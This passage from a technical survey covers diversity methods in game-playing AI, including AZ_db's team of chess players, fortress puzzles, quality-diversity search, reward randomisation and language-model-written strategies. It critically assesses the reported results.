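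This reward alone would be a poor way to train chess players, because a policy could earn it by playing badly in a recognisable way, such as giving away the queen on move five. Zahavy's earlier method, DOMiNO, therefore also requires the policies to be good. As *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) explains, the first policy trains only on the task, and every other policy has to earn at least a fixed share of the first one's average reward. Training puts more weight on the task when a policy falls below that share, and more weight on being different when it is above. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) tested this on simulated bodies that learn to stand and walk, including a set of ten policies with a required share of 90%. Lowering the required share allowed more diversity, and the number of policies made little difference to how well they did the task.

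### A reward for putting the pieces elsewhere

AZ_db applies DOMiNO's diversity reward to chess. Each player *i* has a profile, *ψ*<sup>*i*</sup>, which records how often each type of piece stands on each square in that player's games and how long the player keeps the right to castle. The program finds the teammate *j* with the most similar profile and measures the distance between the two profiles, *ℓ*. In a position *s* with features *φ*(*s*), the player's diversity reward is

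(1 − (*ℓ*/*ℓ*<sub>0</sub>)³) × *φ*(*s*) · (*ψ*<sup>*i*</sup> − *ψ*<sup>*j*</sup>),

where *ℓ*<sub>0</sub> is a target distance that the researchers choose.

For example, suppose the profile covers only two squares for White's king: e1 (where it starts) and g1 (where it lands after castling kingside). One player's king spends 30% of the game on e1 and 60% on g1, while the nearest teammate's spends 50% and 40%. The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, and the distance between the profiles is 0.28. If the target distance is 0.5, the first factor is 0.82. The player then gets a reward of 0.16 in every position with its king on g1 and −0.16 in every position with it on e1, so the player learns to castle even earlier.

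The first factor shrinks as the two players move apart and reaches 0 at the target distance. Beyond that distance it is negative, which pulls the players back together. This keeps them from placing pieces in ever stranger ways just to increase the distance.

Another weight sets how much each player's training depends on winning and how much on being different. Player 0 is trained only to win. The network predicts the game result and the future diversity reward separately, and the other players use both predictions when they search, so they choose moves partly for style, even in evaluation games. When the researchers switched off the diversity part in those games, the team gained less from having several players.

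### Ten players for the price of one

Zahavy and colleagues trained AZ_db and a new copy of AlphaZero with the same settings and the same number of games. AZ_db's ten players split those games, so each played far fewer than AlphaZero did. The new AlphaZero did as well as the published version against Stockfish 8, a chess program released in 2016, so it was a fair opponent. A full-size run took a week. For experiments that needed many runs, the researchers used a smaller version with five players, which trained in less than a day but was much weaker.

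The players' opponents came from a form of PSRO in which all the players learn at the same time. Each player faced a mixture of itself and the lower-numbered players. Player 0 had only itself to face, so it trained by ordinary self-play. It is a useful comparison because it differs from AlphaZero mainly in sharing a network with the nine other players.

### How differently do they play?

The players have different styles. Player 2 castles early on the king's side as White, while player 3 castles later and sometimes on the queen's side. Most of the players push their central pawns, but player 5 tends to move the pawn in front of the king's knight and develop a bishop behind it. Player 2 also often puts a rook on the third rank, where the other players rarely have one.

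The players differ less when measured over the whole game. The queen stays on the board for 48% to 52% of the game, depending on the player, and a rook lasts about 60% for most players and 62% for player 3. All ten play sound, recognisable chess. The players chose different moves in eight popular openings, but grandmasters had played all of those moves at the highest level. A few were unfashionable, such as bringing the bishop to d3 on move six of the Najdorf, a well-known defence for Black.

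Zahavy and colleagues then counted how many different moves the team chose in each of 3,233 opening positions.

| Simulated lines of play per move | Average number of different moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 400 | 2.45 |
| 100,000 | 1.65 |

These averages are low for a team of ten. An average of 1.65 means that all ten choose the same move in at least 35% of the positions. With a single simulation, when players more or less follow the network's first choice, they all agree in at least 74%. Much of the variety therefore appears only when the players search, and a deep search removes some of it.

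One explanation is the spinning-top hypothesis, which predicts the most variety at medium strength. Zahavy and colleagues also offer a simpler one. The diversity reward uses profiles from training games, which were played with 400 simulations per move, so training may have made the players differ at that level of search but not at others. The count fits both explanations, because 400 simulations is both the medium level and the training level. Training a team with 10,000 simulations per move would help to decide between them.

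### Games against AlphaZero

To measure strength, the researchers matched each player against AlphaZero in 74 openings, as both White and Black, and repeated every game with 500 random seeds. The table gives the average scores.

| AZ_db player | Score | Elo lead over AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Player 3, the weakest | 53.1% | 21 |
| Player 0, the strongest | 54.3% | 30 |
| A player chosen for each opening | 57.2% | 50 |
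| The best player for each opening, with hindsight | 58.6% | 60 |

All ten players beat AlphaZero on average, so several distinct players can all be superhuman. The diversity reward reduced their strength very little, as the weakest was only 9 Elo points behind player 0.

Player 0 alone was already 30 points ahead of AlphaZero, so more than half of the 50-point lead didn't come from choosing between players. Player 0 had this advantage even though it received no diversity reward and played far fewer games of its own than AlphaZero. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to the shared network, which learned from a wider range of games. This is plausible, but they trained only one full-size AZ_db and compared it with one AlphaZero. The 500 repetitions remove most of the luck in individual games but not the luck in training. If two ordinary AlphaZero runs can differ by 30 points, player 0's lead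 could be due to chance.

The other 20 points come from specialisation. Player 0 had the best average score but was not the best in any single opening. Player 2 scored highest as White (69.9%, against 68.3% for player 0), and player 9 scored highest as Black (40.4%, against 40.2% for player 0). All ten players did about equally well in some openings, while a few were clearly better than the rest in others.

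For each game, the researchers picked a player based on how every player had done against AlphaZero in the same opening with the other 499 seeds. This is a fair test of whether the players specialise, because the choice never used the game being predicted. But like a grandmaster's preparation for a known opponent, this method relies on past games against that opponent, and a team facing a new opponent would have no such record.

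The size of the gain is also uncertain. Three simpler rules, including picking the player with the best average, gave leads of 40 or 41 points. The rule that gave 50 passes over the player with the best average only when another player is almost exactly level, so it is hard to see why it would add about 10 points. Some of the difference may be chance, and about 40 is the safer estimate.

The 60-point figure is an upper limit that any practical method is unlikely to reach. An average over 500 games can easily be off by two percentage points. Even if all ten players were equally good in every opening, picking the highest of ten such averages afterwards would appear to add about three points to the score.

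### The Penrose positions

Puzzles are a harder test for a chess program than games, because their authors can set up positions that self-play never reaches. In 2017, the mathematician Roger Penrose published a position in which Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, while White has only a king and four pawns. Black can't use this advantage because the queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw simply by keeping the king on light squares.

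The chess journalist Peter Doggers, in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*, reported that Stockfish 8 still evaluated Black as the equivalent of 28 pawns ahead after five minutes. The three bishops make the position harder for a computer because they add so many pointless moves to examine. Penrose saw the position as a way to study how human thought, which he suspects may depend on quantum effects in the brain, differs from computation.

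Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 positions of this kind. They include two by Penrose, many variations on them, and other fortresses, which are positions where the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side can't break. The program has to estimate the result rather than find a move, with 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a win. It gets credit if its estimate after searching is within 0.25 of the true result. In the original Penrose position, AlphaZero's network alone predicted a win for White, but after a search AlphaZero predicted a loss for White.

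The researchers used the small version of AlphaZero to find out what makes these positions difficult. It solved 3.6% of them, and 11.8% of a second set of puzzles with solutions several moves long. It then practised through self-play without seeing any solutions, starting half its games from the normal position and half from a puzzle. Its solve rates rose to 96.2% and 76.5%. With practice from the middle of the long puzzles and more random exploration, it solved 94.1% of the second set. It solved the entire first set after the researchers also varied how close the practice games were to an automatic draw under the fifty-move rule.

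AlphaZero's method can therefore handle these positions, and it failed because it had never seen anything like them. This is evidence against the idea that the positions require something beyond computation. But AlphaZero did not generalize far from the positions it practised on. After practising on 36 positions, it solved 15 of 17 new ones that were variations on those 36. When the researchers held back the original Penrose position and all its variations from practice, it solved only 2 of 17.

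The reason for using a diverse team to solve puzzles is that if each player's habits lead to different kinds of position, an unusual puzzle is more likely to be familiar to at least one of them.

### Did the team solve more puzzles?

The main test used the full-size AZ_db and AlphaZero, which had not practised on any of the puzzles. Each player simulated 100 million lines of play per position, the most the computer's memory allowed. The test included the Penrose positions, the long puzzles (the Challenge set) and three larger collections. The table's "chosen" column shows the results when a rule picks one player for each puzzle without using the solution. The last column counts a puzzle as solved if any of the ten players solved it.

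| Puzzle set | Puzzles | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Chosen | Any player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite | 1,088 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Lichess | 560 | 93.7% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Hard Talkchess | 200 | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Penrose | 53 | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Challenge | 15 | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |

The Hard Talkchess row has the best evidence for the team. Computer-chess enthusiasts collected these puzzles over the years because engines got them wrong. By choosing a player, the team solved 9 percentage points more of them than player 0 did, or about 18 more puzzles. The gains in the first two rows are small, partly because player 0 had already solved nearly everything.

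On the two sets that the researchers assembled to trick computers, choosing a player did no better than using player 0. AlphaZero solved 24 of the Penrose positions, player 0 solved about 27, the chosen players solved about 26, and all ten players together solved 29. The Challenge set is so small that one puzzle changes the score by almost 7 points.

The scoring of the Penrose set is also a problem, because a player can do better just by predicting draws more often, whether or not it recognises a fortress. Of the set's 53 positions, 46 are draws, so a program that called every position a draw would score 87%, well above every result in the table.

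In their abstract, Zahavy and colleagues write that AZ_db solves "twice as many challenging puzzles" as AlphaZero, but the full-size results don't support this. The closest result was on Hard Talkchess with a shorter search of 1 million lines, where AlphaZero solved 32% and the chosen players 60%, but AlphaZero's rate varied by about 10 percentage points between repetitions. With the same search, AlphaZero beat the team on the Challenge set, 29% to 18%.

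News coverage made the gain look even larger. Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’* reported that AlphaZero solved under 4% of the Penrose positions and that the diverse team solved more than half. The first figure comes from the small AlphaZero with a short search, and the second from the full-size team with a search a hundred times longer. With equal training and search, AlphaZero solved 45% and the team solved 50% using the chosen players' answers, or 55% if any player's answer counts.

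### More attempts or more variety?

A team of ten gets ten attempts at each puzzle, which could help even if the players were identical. To test this, Zahavy and colleagues used the smaller version of AZ_db to compare a team of different players with a team made only of player 0, which searched each position several times with different random seeds. The diverse team solved more Lichess puzzles at every team size and search length, whether the researchers chose one player's answer or counted a puzzle as solved if any player solved it. This is the clearest sign that variety itself helps, because both teams had the same number of attempts.

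The extra computing time could instead go to a longer search by a single player. When player 0's search grew from 1 million to 100 million lines, its score on Hard Talkchess rose from 50% to 68%, while choosing among ten players with the short search reached 60%. On Lichess, the longer search took player 0 from 87% to 96%, and choosing among ten players reached 94%. These comparisons show that a longer search achieves much of the same effect, but they don't prove that it is the better use of time, because the single player used ten times as much computing as the whole team. The team still had an advantage on both sets when every player searched 100 million lines, the longest search possible.

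A better single program can also fix some of these blind spots. Stockfish 15, given 20 minutes per move, solved 88% of Hard Talkchess and 57% of the Penrose set, more than AZ_db's chosen players on both. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with added code for recognising fortresses, solved 58% of the Penrose set.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network with a different internal design that recognises some fortresses without special code. In one computer tournament, the open-source program Leela Chess Zero used a related network to build a fortress from a lost position against Stockfish. The paper's network assigned 93% probability to the only drawing move and estimated a 76% chance of a draw. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated itself as winning by the equivalent of seven pawns. This is one example and not a measured success rate, but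 it involved no team.

### Knowing which player is right

The last two columns of the puzzle table show how much a team loses when the rule picks a player with the wrong answer. On Hard Talkchess, 84% of the puzzles were solved by at least one player, but the rule picked a player with the right answer for only 78%.

Every player searches the position, and AZ_db then chooses one by comparing their search statistics under one of several rules. It can pick the player whose top move received the most visits, or the player with the highest expected result. A more cautious rule subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each expected result before comparing them. The rule used for the puzzle table picks the player with the lowest expected result among those whose expected result is close to the highest.

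That last step guards against overconfidence, a serious problem for any rule of this kind. If nine players correctly rate a position as a draw and the tenth wrongly rates it as a win, the tenth has the highest expectation. Fortresses cause this mistake, which may be why choosing a player didn't help on the Penrose set. Picking the lowest of the highest expectations helps only if several players' expectations are close to the highest.

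Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, studied the problem of choosing with a much simpler team. They were inspired by a series of tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which people played with the help of chess programs. These mixed teams, known as centaurs, consistently took the top places, although the programs were already stronger than any human. Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced the human with Maia, a network that imitates human players rated about 1900, and paired it with a Leela network of similar strength that had learned only by self-play. Neither network looked ahead. When the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. The table gives the team's average score over 1,000 games against a weak setting of Stockfish.

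| Manager | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Maia alone) | 0.40 |
| None (Leela alone) | 0.35 |
| Stockfish, looking one move ahead | 0.48 |
| Stockfish, at the best depth tested | 0.50 |
| A network trained to choose | 0.54 |
| A simulation of how the game would continue | 0.80 |

The last manager is unrealistic because it could run the opponent's own program to see what would happen after each move, but it shows how much could be gained by combining the two players. Choosing at random gave a score between the two players' individual scores, so the gain depends entirely on how the manager chooses.

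A stronger manager helped surprisingly little. At its deepest setting, the Stockfish manager would have scored 0.94 playing alone, but the team never scored above about 0.50 at any setting. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that an expert judges a move by how well the expert would play on from there, so it may choose a move that leads to a brilliant attack too difficult for Maia and Leela to carry out. The trained network did better, although it received only the position and not the two suggested moves. It learned from results which player to choose in a given position.

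This advantage disappeared in less equal teams. With a somewhat stronger Leela, the trained network still improved on the better player, but by less than the Stockfish manager did. With larger differences in strength, neither manager improved on the better player, although the simulation showed that much improvement was still possible. The simulation used the weaker player's moves sparingly, so the weaker player seems to help in a few important decisions that are hard to identify. AZ_db avoids part of this difficulty because its ten players are almost equally strong.

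A program doesn't need to work out which of several competing specialists is right if its designers know in advance when each one is useful. Helfenstein and Czech (2024), in *Checkmating One, by Using Many*, trained separate networks for the opening, the middlegame and the endgame, and switched between them during play. This gained up to 122 Elo points over a single network. But only one network is responsible for any given position, so the method divides the work between networks rather than offering a choice of styles.

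### Does it matter whom the players train against?

AZ_db's variety could come from the diversity reward or from the opponents that each player trains against. Zahavy and colleagues compared six ways of choosing opponents, from plain self-play and random teammates to several versions of PSRO. They tested each method with and without the diversity reward, and with and without identifying the opposing teammate to a player during its search. None of the six consistently produced better puzzle solvers. The researchers call their use of PSRO arbitrary and suggest that elaborate ways of choosing opponents add little because chess is largely transitive.

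This result is narrow. The comparison used the small version of AZ_db and scored it on puzzles, but PSRO is mainly meant to make a population harder to exploit. A way of choosing opponents that doesn't improve puzzle scores might still protect a player from an attacker who looks for its weaknesses.

*Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) evolved chess programs over many generations in a much smaller experiment and found that their style depended heavily on their opponents. When the programs played against copies of the same model, their distinctive habits disappeared within 7 to 13 generations. When they played against a different chess engine, two clear styles emerged from the same design and goal. One opened with a knight and played short games, and the other opened with the c-pawn and played long ones. The paper suggests that AlphaZero's self-play may suppress variety in the same way.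 However, the evolved programs were very weak and had no reward for being different. AZ_db's players kept separate habits while training only against one another, so a diversity reward may be able to substitute for an unfamiliar opponent.

### Chess styles since AZ_db

More recent chess projects have obtained clearer styles, but in much weaker programs. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) made ten copies of a small language model that had learned chess from written game records, and trained each copy on the games of one grandmaster, such as Magnus Carlsen or Hikaru Nakamura. They then combined the five strongest copies into one model, with a learned router that chooses which copies to use at each move.

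The combined model played better than any of its members and better than similar models trained on everyone's games together. But its opponent was Stockfish at its lowest settings, and the best individual copies scored only about 60% against the weakest of these. Frisoni and colleagues also found it hard to distinguish the grandmasters' styles by their moves, because elite players know a wide range of positions and often choose the same accurate move. AZ_db's players similarly agreed more often when they searched deeply.

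*CHSM8* (2026) lets the user describe in ordinary language how the program should play, including which opening to use and how strong to be, and one model tries to follow the description. This allows far more styles than a fixed set of ten codes. But the model doesn't search, and according to the paper, engines that do are still far stronger.

Google DeepMind has also applied the idea of diversity to the puzzles themselves. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) trained a network to compose positions with a single winning move that is hard to see. The network earned more reward when a deep search rated the move much higher than a shallow search did. The researchers added a filter to keep the puzzles varied, and chess experts judged some of the puzzles as creative and enjoyable as those by human composers.

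*Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a similar filter with a different kind of network. The filter rejects positions too similar to others in the same or earlier batches, and checks that the opponent's replies are different enough. Since AlphaZero overcame most of its blind spots once it could practise on unusual positions, a large, varied supply of such puzzles might improve a single player more than nine teammates would.

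## Can a search find strategies whose differences nobody specified?

AZ_db's chess players learned to put their pieces in different places because their diversity reward measured average piece positions. A difference that hardly affects those averages, such as how a player answers one particular threat, added almost nothing to the reward. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, also chose in advance which differences to measure when looking for weaknesses in a trained football team. The search divided the pitch into 160 cells and looked for situations, with the ball in each cell, in which the team did especially badly. This finds weaknesses all over the pitch, but if the team has two unrelated weaknesses with the ball in the same cell, the search may keep only one.

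When designers choose the features on which strategies must differ, they get variety in those features, so they need to know in advance which differences matter. Some methods reduce this need by changing the game's rewards, and others by having a language model judge whether a strategy is new.

### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

Much of this work builds on two older search methods. One is novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed. It ignores how well a solution performs and fills an archive in four steps.

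1. Take a solution from the archive and change it slightly.
2. Run the new solution and describe its behaviour with a few numbers, such as where a robot ends up.
3. Measure how close that behaviour is to its nearest neighbours in the archive.
4. Add the solution if it fills a gap, then repeat.

Rewarding novelty can succeed where rewarding progress toward a goal fails. A robot rewarded for getting closer to a maze's exit can get stuck in a dead end beside it, while one rewarded for reaching new places eventually gets out. The drawback is that most unusual ways of playing a game are bad.

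MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity method, one that looks for many solutions that are both good and different from each other. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used it for Core War, a game in which programs share one computer's memory and try to crash each other. They sorted programs into a grid by how many parallel processes each one starts and how much of the memory it touches. The search then repeated four steps.

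1. Pick a program at random from the grid.
2. Change it. Here a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rewrites the program.
3. Run the new program against the opponents to find its score and its cell.
4. Put it in that cell if the cell is empty or the current occupant has a lower score. Otherwise discard it.

Suppose the best program so far starts hundreds of processes and scores 0.9, and a new one starts a single process and scores 0.4. A search that keeps only the best program would discard the new one. MAP-Elites keeps it until a better program of the same kind replaces it. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, compare this to judging an ant's speed against other ants rather than against a cheetah.

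Weak but unusual programs can be useful starting points for strong ones. When Kumar and colleagues put all programs into a single cell, so that they all competed with one another, the search found weaker programs, especially in later rounds. Variety during the search therefore helped even for finding one strong program.

Both methods still need someone to choose the numbers that describe behaviour. A Core War program with a clever new trick lands in the same cell as an ordinary one if it starts as many processes and touches as much memory.

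### Training under the wrong rewards

*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) finds new strategies by changing the players' rewards. Its main example is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. The table gives the payoff of the hunter who chooses the row.

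| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | −10 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 1 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, although it pays each hunter only 1 instead of 4.

If the partner hunts stag with probability *q*, hunting stag scores 4*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 14*q* − 10 on average, and hunting hare scores 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 2*q* + 1. Stag is better only if *q* is above 11/12, or about 92%. Ordinary training starts from random policies and shifts each hunter towards whichever choice currently scores higher. If both start out hunting stag less than 92% of the time, each shifts towards hare, which makes stag an even worse choice for the other.

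Tang and colleagues proved that, with these payoffs, training reaches the stag equilibrium from at most 16% of random starts. If the hunters adjust in very small steps, the actual share is 1 in 72, because they reach it only when their two starting probabilities of hunting stag average more than 11/12.

Now suppose the payoff for hunting stag alone is 0 instead of −10. Stag becomes the better choice once *q* is above 1/2, and half of all random starts lead to it. The hunters can then keep hunting stag when the true payoffs return, because each now has a partner who almost always does the same.

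Tang and colleagues search without knowing which payoff to change by drawing all four at random between −1 and 1. They proved that each draw has at least a 40% chance of leading to the stag equilibrium. Ten draws therefore find it at least 99.4% of the time, compared with about 13% for ten ordinary runs with small steps.

In larger games the reward is usually a weighted sum of events, so the method randomises the weights. It trains a pair of policies under each set of weights, scores every pair under the true rewards, and continues training the best pair under the true rewards. In Monster-Hunt, played on a 5×5 grid, two players get 5 points each for catching a monster together, 2 for eating an apple and −2 for meeting the monster alone. Reward randomisation consistently found a better strategy than six alternatives, including DIAYN, a skill-discovery method that rewards a policy for being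 recognisable. In the better strategy, the players met first and then went after the monster side by side.

The strangest strategies came from a two-player version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller cells. Under one set of reward weights, the players kept taking turns splitting their own cell and letting the other eat part of it. When losing mass carried no penalty, the method's final policy scored 8.9, compared with 3.3 from training the same number of policies under the true rewards. With the penalty, the gap was much smaller, at 4.3 against 3.8. Each result comes from only three runs.

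Tang and colleagues also trained a player against a mix of the strategies they had found, without telling it which one it faced. In Agar.io, they switched its opponent from competitive to cooperative halfway through a game. In the second half, the player scored 2.5, between a purely competitive player (1.1) and a purely cooperative one (3.6). When the opponent switched from cooperative to competitive instead, the player scored 0.7, almost as much as the competitive player's 0.8.

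The designer still has to choose which rewards to vary. In Agar.io, these were only the bonus for eating the other player and the degree to which players shared their rewards. Players learned to take turns being eaten, though neither reward specifies this, so the resulting strategies can differ in ways the designer never thought of. In chess, the only reward is for the result, so a designer would have to invent other events to reward.

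### A language model that writes the players

Dharna and colleagues go further and let a language model choose how the strategies differ. Each strategy is a Python program that reads the state of the game and returns an action. In a single rewrite, the model can replace a fixed rule with a program that plans ahead or learns as it plays, a change that would take very many small random edits. Their main method, Quality-Diversity Self-Play, keeps an archive of programs for each side of a game and repeats five steps.

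1. Pick a program from each archive and play them against each other.
2. Give the language model both programs, the result and some similar programs from the archive, and have it write a new program unlike any of them. If the new program fails basic tests, the model revises it.
3. Turn the program into a list of 64 numbers with a text-embedding model, and use these to find its nearest neighbours in the archive.
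4. Have the language model compare the newcomer with those neighbours. If it judges the newcomer to be new, add it.
5. If not, test the newcomer and its single nearest neighbour against the other side's archive, and keep the better one.

Step 5 uses MAP-Elites' competition within niches, but nobody defines the niches beforehand. Dharna and colleagues therefore call the method "dimensionless", although they acknowledge that it can only detect differences that the two models can represent.

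They compared it with two simpler variants and an open-loop baseline. The novelty-search variant leaves out step 5 and never removes a program. The vanilla variant keeps just one program per side and asks the language model to improve it. The open-loop baseline works like the vanilla variant, but the model sees only the previous program and no results, to test how much it can do without feedback.

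### Car Tag

The test game was Car Tag, in which a pursuer chases an evader across an endless plane. The pursuer is two-thirds faster but can't turn sharply, while the evader can change direction instantly. The evader wins if it avoids capture for 1,000 steps. Each method started with one simple program per side and used GPT-4o, an older language model, to write 250 programs per side.

Some pursuer programs predicted the evader's path with statistical methods. Others used tree search, as chess programs do, or evolved a new plan at every step. The best pursuers searched ahead, while the best evaders followed simple rules, such as moving away from the point where the pursuer was heading.

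Dharna and colleagues held a tournament between each method's best programs and several written by people. The quality-diversity method's pursuer was at least as good as two strong human-written pursuers, and its evader matched a strong human-written one. But the vanilla variant produced the evader with the highest Elo rating, and even the open-loop baseline's pursuer beat the same two human-written pursuers. The differences between methods were not statistically significant. Dharna and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had already learned good pursuit methods from textbooks and public code, so it needed little feedback to write one.

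The evidence for diversity is stronger. The researchers reduced the 64 numbers for each program to two and divided the resulting map into 625 cells. The two methods that sought novelty filled significantly more cells than the vanilla variant and the open-loop baseline. The quality-diversity method also had the highest average quality across the map, counting empty cells as 0, but its lead was statistically significant only for evaders. Each method had three runs.

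A search that altered programs without a language model filled one cell in 250 steps and at most four in 100,000 steps. Without handwritten rules for which parts of the code to change, none of its programs ran. The language model's knowledge of how to write a working program was essential.

### Does different code mean different play?

The map shows differences in the programs' text, which may not reflect differences in their strategies. The text includes each program's name and a short description of its method, so two programs can look far apart partly because of these labels. The map also uses the same embedding model that the search used to find neighbours.

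One of the published evaders places an imaginary obstacle near itself and steers away from it. The obstacle's position depends only on the direction of the pursuer, and in effect the evader always runs at 67.5 degrees to the line leading straight away from the pursuer. One line of code could produce the same play, though its text would look completely different. Changing the angle would hardly affect the text, but the evader would play differently.

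In a larger test, *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar and colleagues ran 96 separate searches from different starting programs. In each round, a search evolved a new program to beat all its earlier champions. They then tested the champions against 317 Core War programs written by people. Over the rounds, the scores of champions from different searches became more similar, but their code embeddings, from the same model Dharna and colleagues used, stayed as spread out as before.

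This convergence was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. It was also a convergence in results, and two programs can beat the same opponents in different ways. But someone who looked only at the embeddings would have missed it. The embeddings do contain some useful information, since a simple linear formula based on them explained 44% of the variation in the share of human programs that each evolved program beat or tied.

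Quality-Diversity Self-Play uses a language model to make the final decision about whether a strategy is new, which may correct some of the embedding's mistakes. However, the model is given only the neighbours that the embedding selects. If a strategy equivalent to the new one but with very different code is elsewhere in the archive, the model never compares the two, and duplicates accumulate.

### When quality depends on the opponent

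MAP-Elites assumes that each solution has its own score and behaviour, but in a two-sided game both depend on the opponent. An evader that survives 1,000 steps against a clumsy pursuer may be worse than one that survives 400 against an expert.

*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in three games. One is Cat-and-mouse, a version of Car Tag with different speeds and small neural networks as players. The method improves one side at a time. It fixes 50 opponents and uses MAP-Elites to find up to 20 different answers to each. It then chooses 50 of the resulting players (up to 1,000) to be the fixed opponents when the other side trains.

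The original rule chose candidates that behaved differently. An image model turned a picture of each game into an embedding, and the rule used these to pick candidates whose games looked different. Under the new rule, each of the 1,000 candidates plays the previous 50 opponents, which are then ranked by how well they do against that candidate. The rule groups candidates with similar rankings and takes the strongest from each group.

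For example, suppose three cats score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 against one mouse and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 against another. The second mouse is harder to catch, but the cats' scores fall in the same order against both, so the two mice pose the same kind of challenge. A mouse would pose a different kind of challenge if the third cat scored highest against it.

The table shows how the cats did when the final sets of players from all the methods met in a tournament. The figures are medians of 20 runs.

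| How the method chose opponents | Best cat's win rate | Worst case with the right cat | Mice needed to beat every cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| By ranking | 56.7% | 0.81 | 2 |
| By appearance | 42.0% | 0.47 | 1 |
| At random | 39.5% | 0.48 | 1 |

The third column takes the best cat for each mouse and reports the lowest of those scores. A value above 0.5 means that for every mouse, the set contains a cat that can catch it. Of the methods in the table, only ranking scored above 0.5. A fourth method, which treats the score against each of the 50 opponents as a separate goal, also did, but its score was lower, at 0.60. With either method, someone would still need to know which cat to use against a given mouse. The differences between methods were much smaller for the mice.

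Choosing players by how their games looked was no better than choosing at random, so embeddings of pictures need the same caution as embeddings of code. Comparing players by whom they beat works better but requires many more games, so Anne and colleagues gave every method the same total number of games.

The last column also shows little strategic variety. Two mice were enough to beat every cat in a set of 50 at least once, and the typical number needed was at most three in all three games. Anne and colleagues conclude that either the games or the small networks allow few distinct winning strategies. Car Tag may have the same limit. If so, many of its 250 programs per side differ in ways that hardly affect who wins.

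### Larger games

Language models can also write programs for more complicated games. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved programs of 500 to 1,700 lines for a capture-the-flag game between two teams of three boats. They turned to code after their reinforcement learning policies failed to beat handwritten ones. Starting from four handwritten strategies, the language model added tactics that none of them contained, such as simulating 23 possible headings before each move. The result came first in the hardware round of a 2026 competition and third in simulation.

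Li and colleagues wanted one strong program, but their results are also relevant to finding varied ones. Whenever the search found a new champion, they added it to the opponents that later programs faced, and they gave extra weight to whichever opponent the champion did worst against. The final programs won 74% of games against opponents from training and 62% against new ones. A rival method, ShinkaEvolve, rejects programs whose code is too similar to that of earlier ones but keeps the same opponents. With the same language model, its programs won 78% of games against familiar opponents and 34% against new ones. The methods differ in other ways too, and Li and colleagues' used more computing, but novel code was not enough to make ShinkaEvolve's programs robust.

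Kumar and colleagues found similar results in Core War, where they evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. As a set, the evolved programs could beat or tie 96% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved program beat or tied only 28% on average. When new programs had to beat up to ten earlier champions from the same search instead of just the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among champions fell by 77%.

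Checking the results of these searches takes a long time. In capture-the-flag, scores from three games had almost no relation to scores from 20 or more, so Li and colleagues had to run many games to judge a program. Their project made over 30,000 calls to language models, and each full evaluation took about ten hours. The evidence is mixed on how much a better language model would help. The stronger of Li and colleagues' two models gave better results with every method, but Kumar and colleagues saw no significant gain from larger models in early tests.

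Car Tag is much simpler than chess or StarCraft II. Its entire state is five numbers, and a player chooses only a direction. Stockfish 8, which AlphaZero beat, played superhuman chess without a neural network, but people had refined its code over many years. None of these projects tried to evolve a varied set of chess engines. The closest work that Kumar and colleagues mention used a language model within PSRO to write players for checkers. Li and colleagues list StarCraft micromanagement (controlling individual units in a fight) as a future step.

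Dharna and colleagues accept that code may not suit every game. They suggest that a language model could instead write varied reward functions for training neural networks. This would combine their approach with reward randomisation, and a designer would not have to list the rewards. SemDiv already does something similar, but its players often failed to behave as described, so training a player to carry out a new idea may be harder than coming up with one.

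## Does diversity in training make a strong player harder to beat?

In Li and colleagues' capture-the-flag project, programs that practised against a growing set of past champions did better against unfamiliar opponents than programs whose code only had to be new. Three larger projects allow a similar comparison among programs that play at least as well as the best humans. AlphaStar trained against a varied league, the Go program KataGo trained mostly against itself, and Ataraxos, which plays the board game Stratego, trained only against itself but used a method designed to prevent cycling.

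A player can be hard to beat on average or in the worst case. Elo ratings and matches against professionals measure average strength, which is how well the player does against the opponents it normally meets. Exploitability measures worst-case strength. Varied training could improve either one without the other.

### AlphaStar's league

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They did this partly to give it a variety of strategies. A program that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Reinforcement learning alone would probably never get it past that stage.

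Human games continued to supply variety during the reinforcement learning that followed. Training penalized agents when their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network. It also sometimes rewarded the main agents for following the strategy of a randomly chosen human game, such as the order of the player's first 20 units and buildings.

Twelve agents trained in parallel for 44 days, each on 32 specialised chips. They regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which grew to almost 900 players. The three types of agent differed mainly in which opponents they played.

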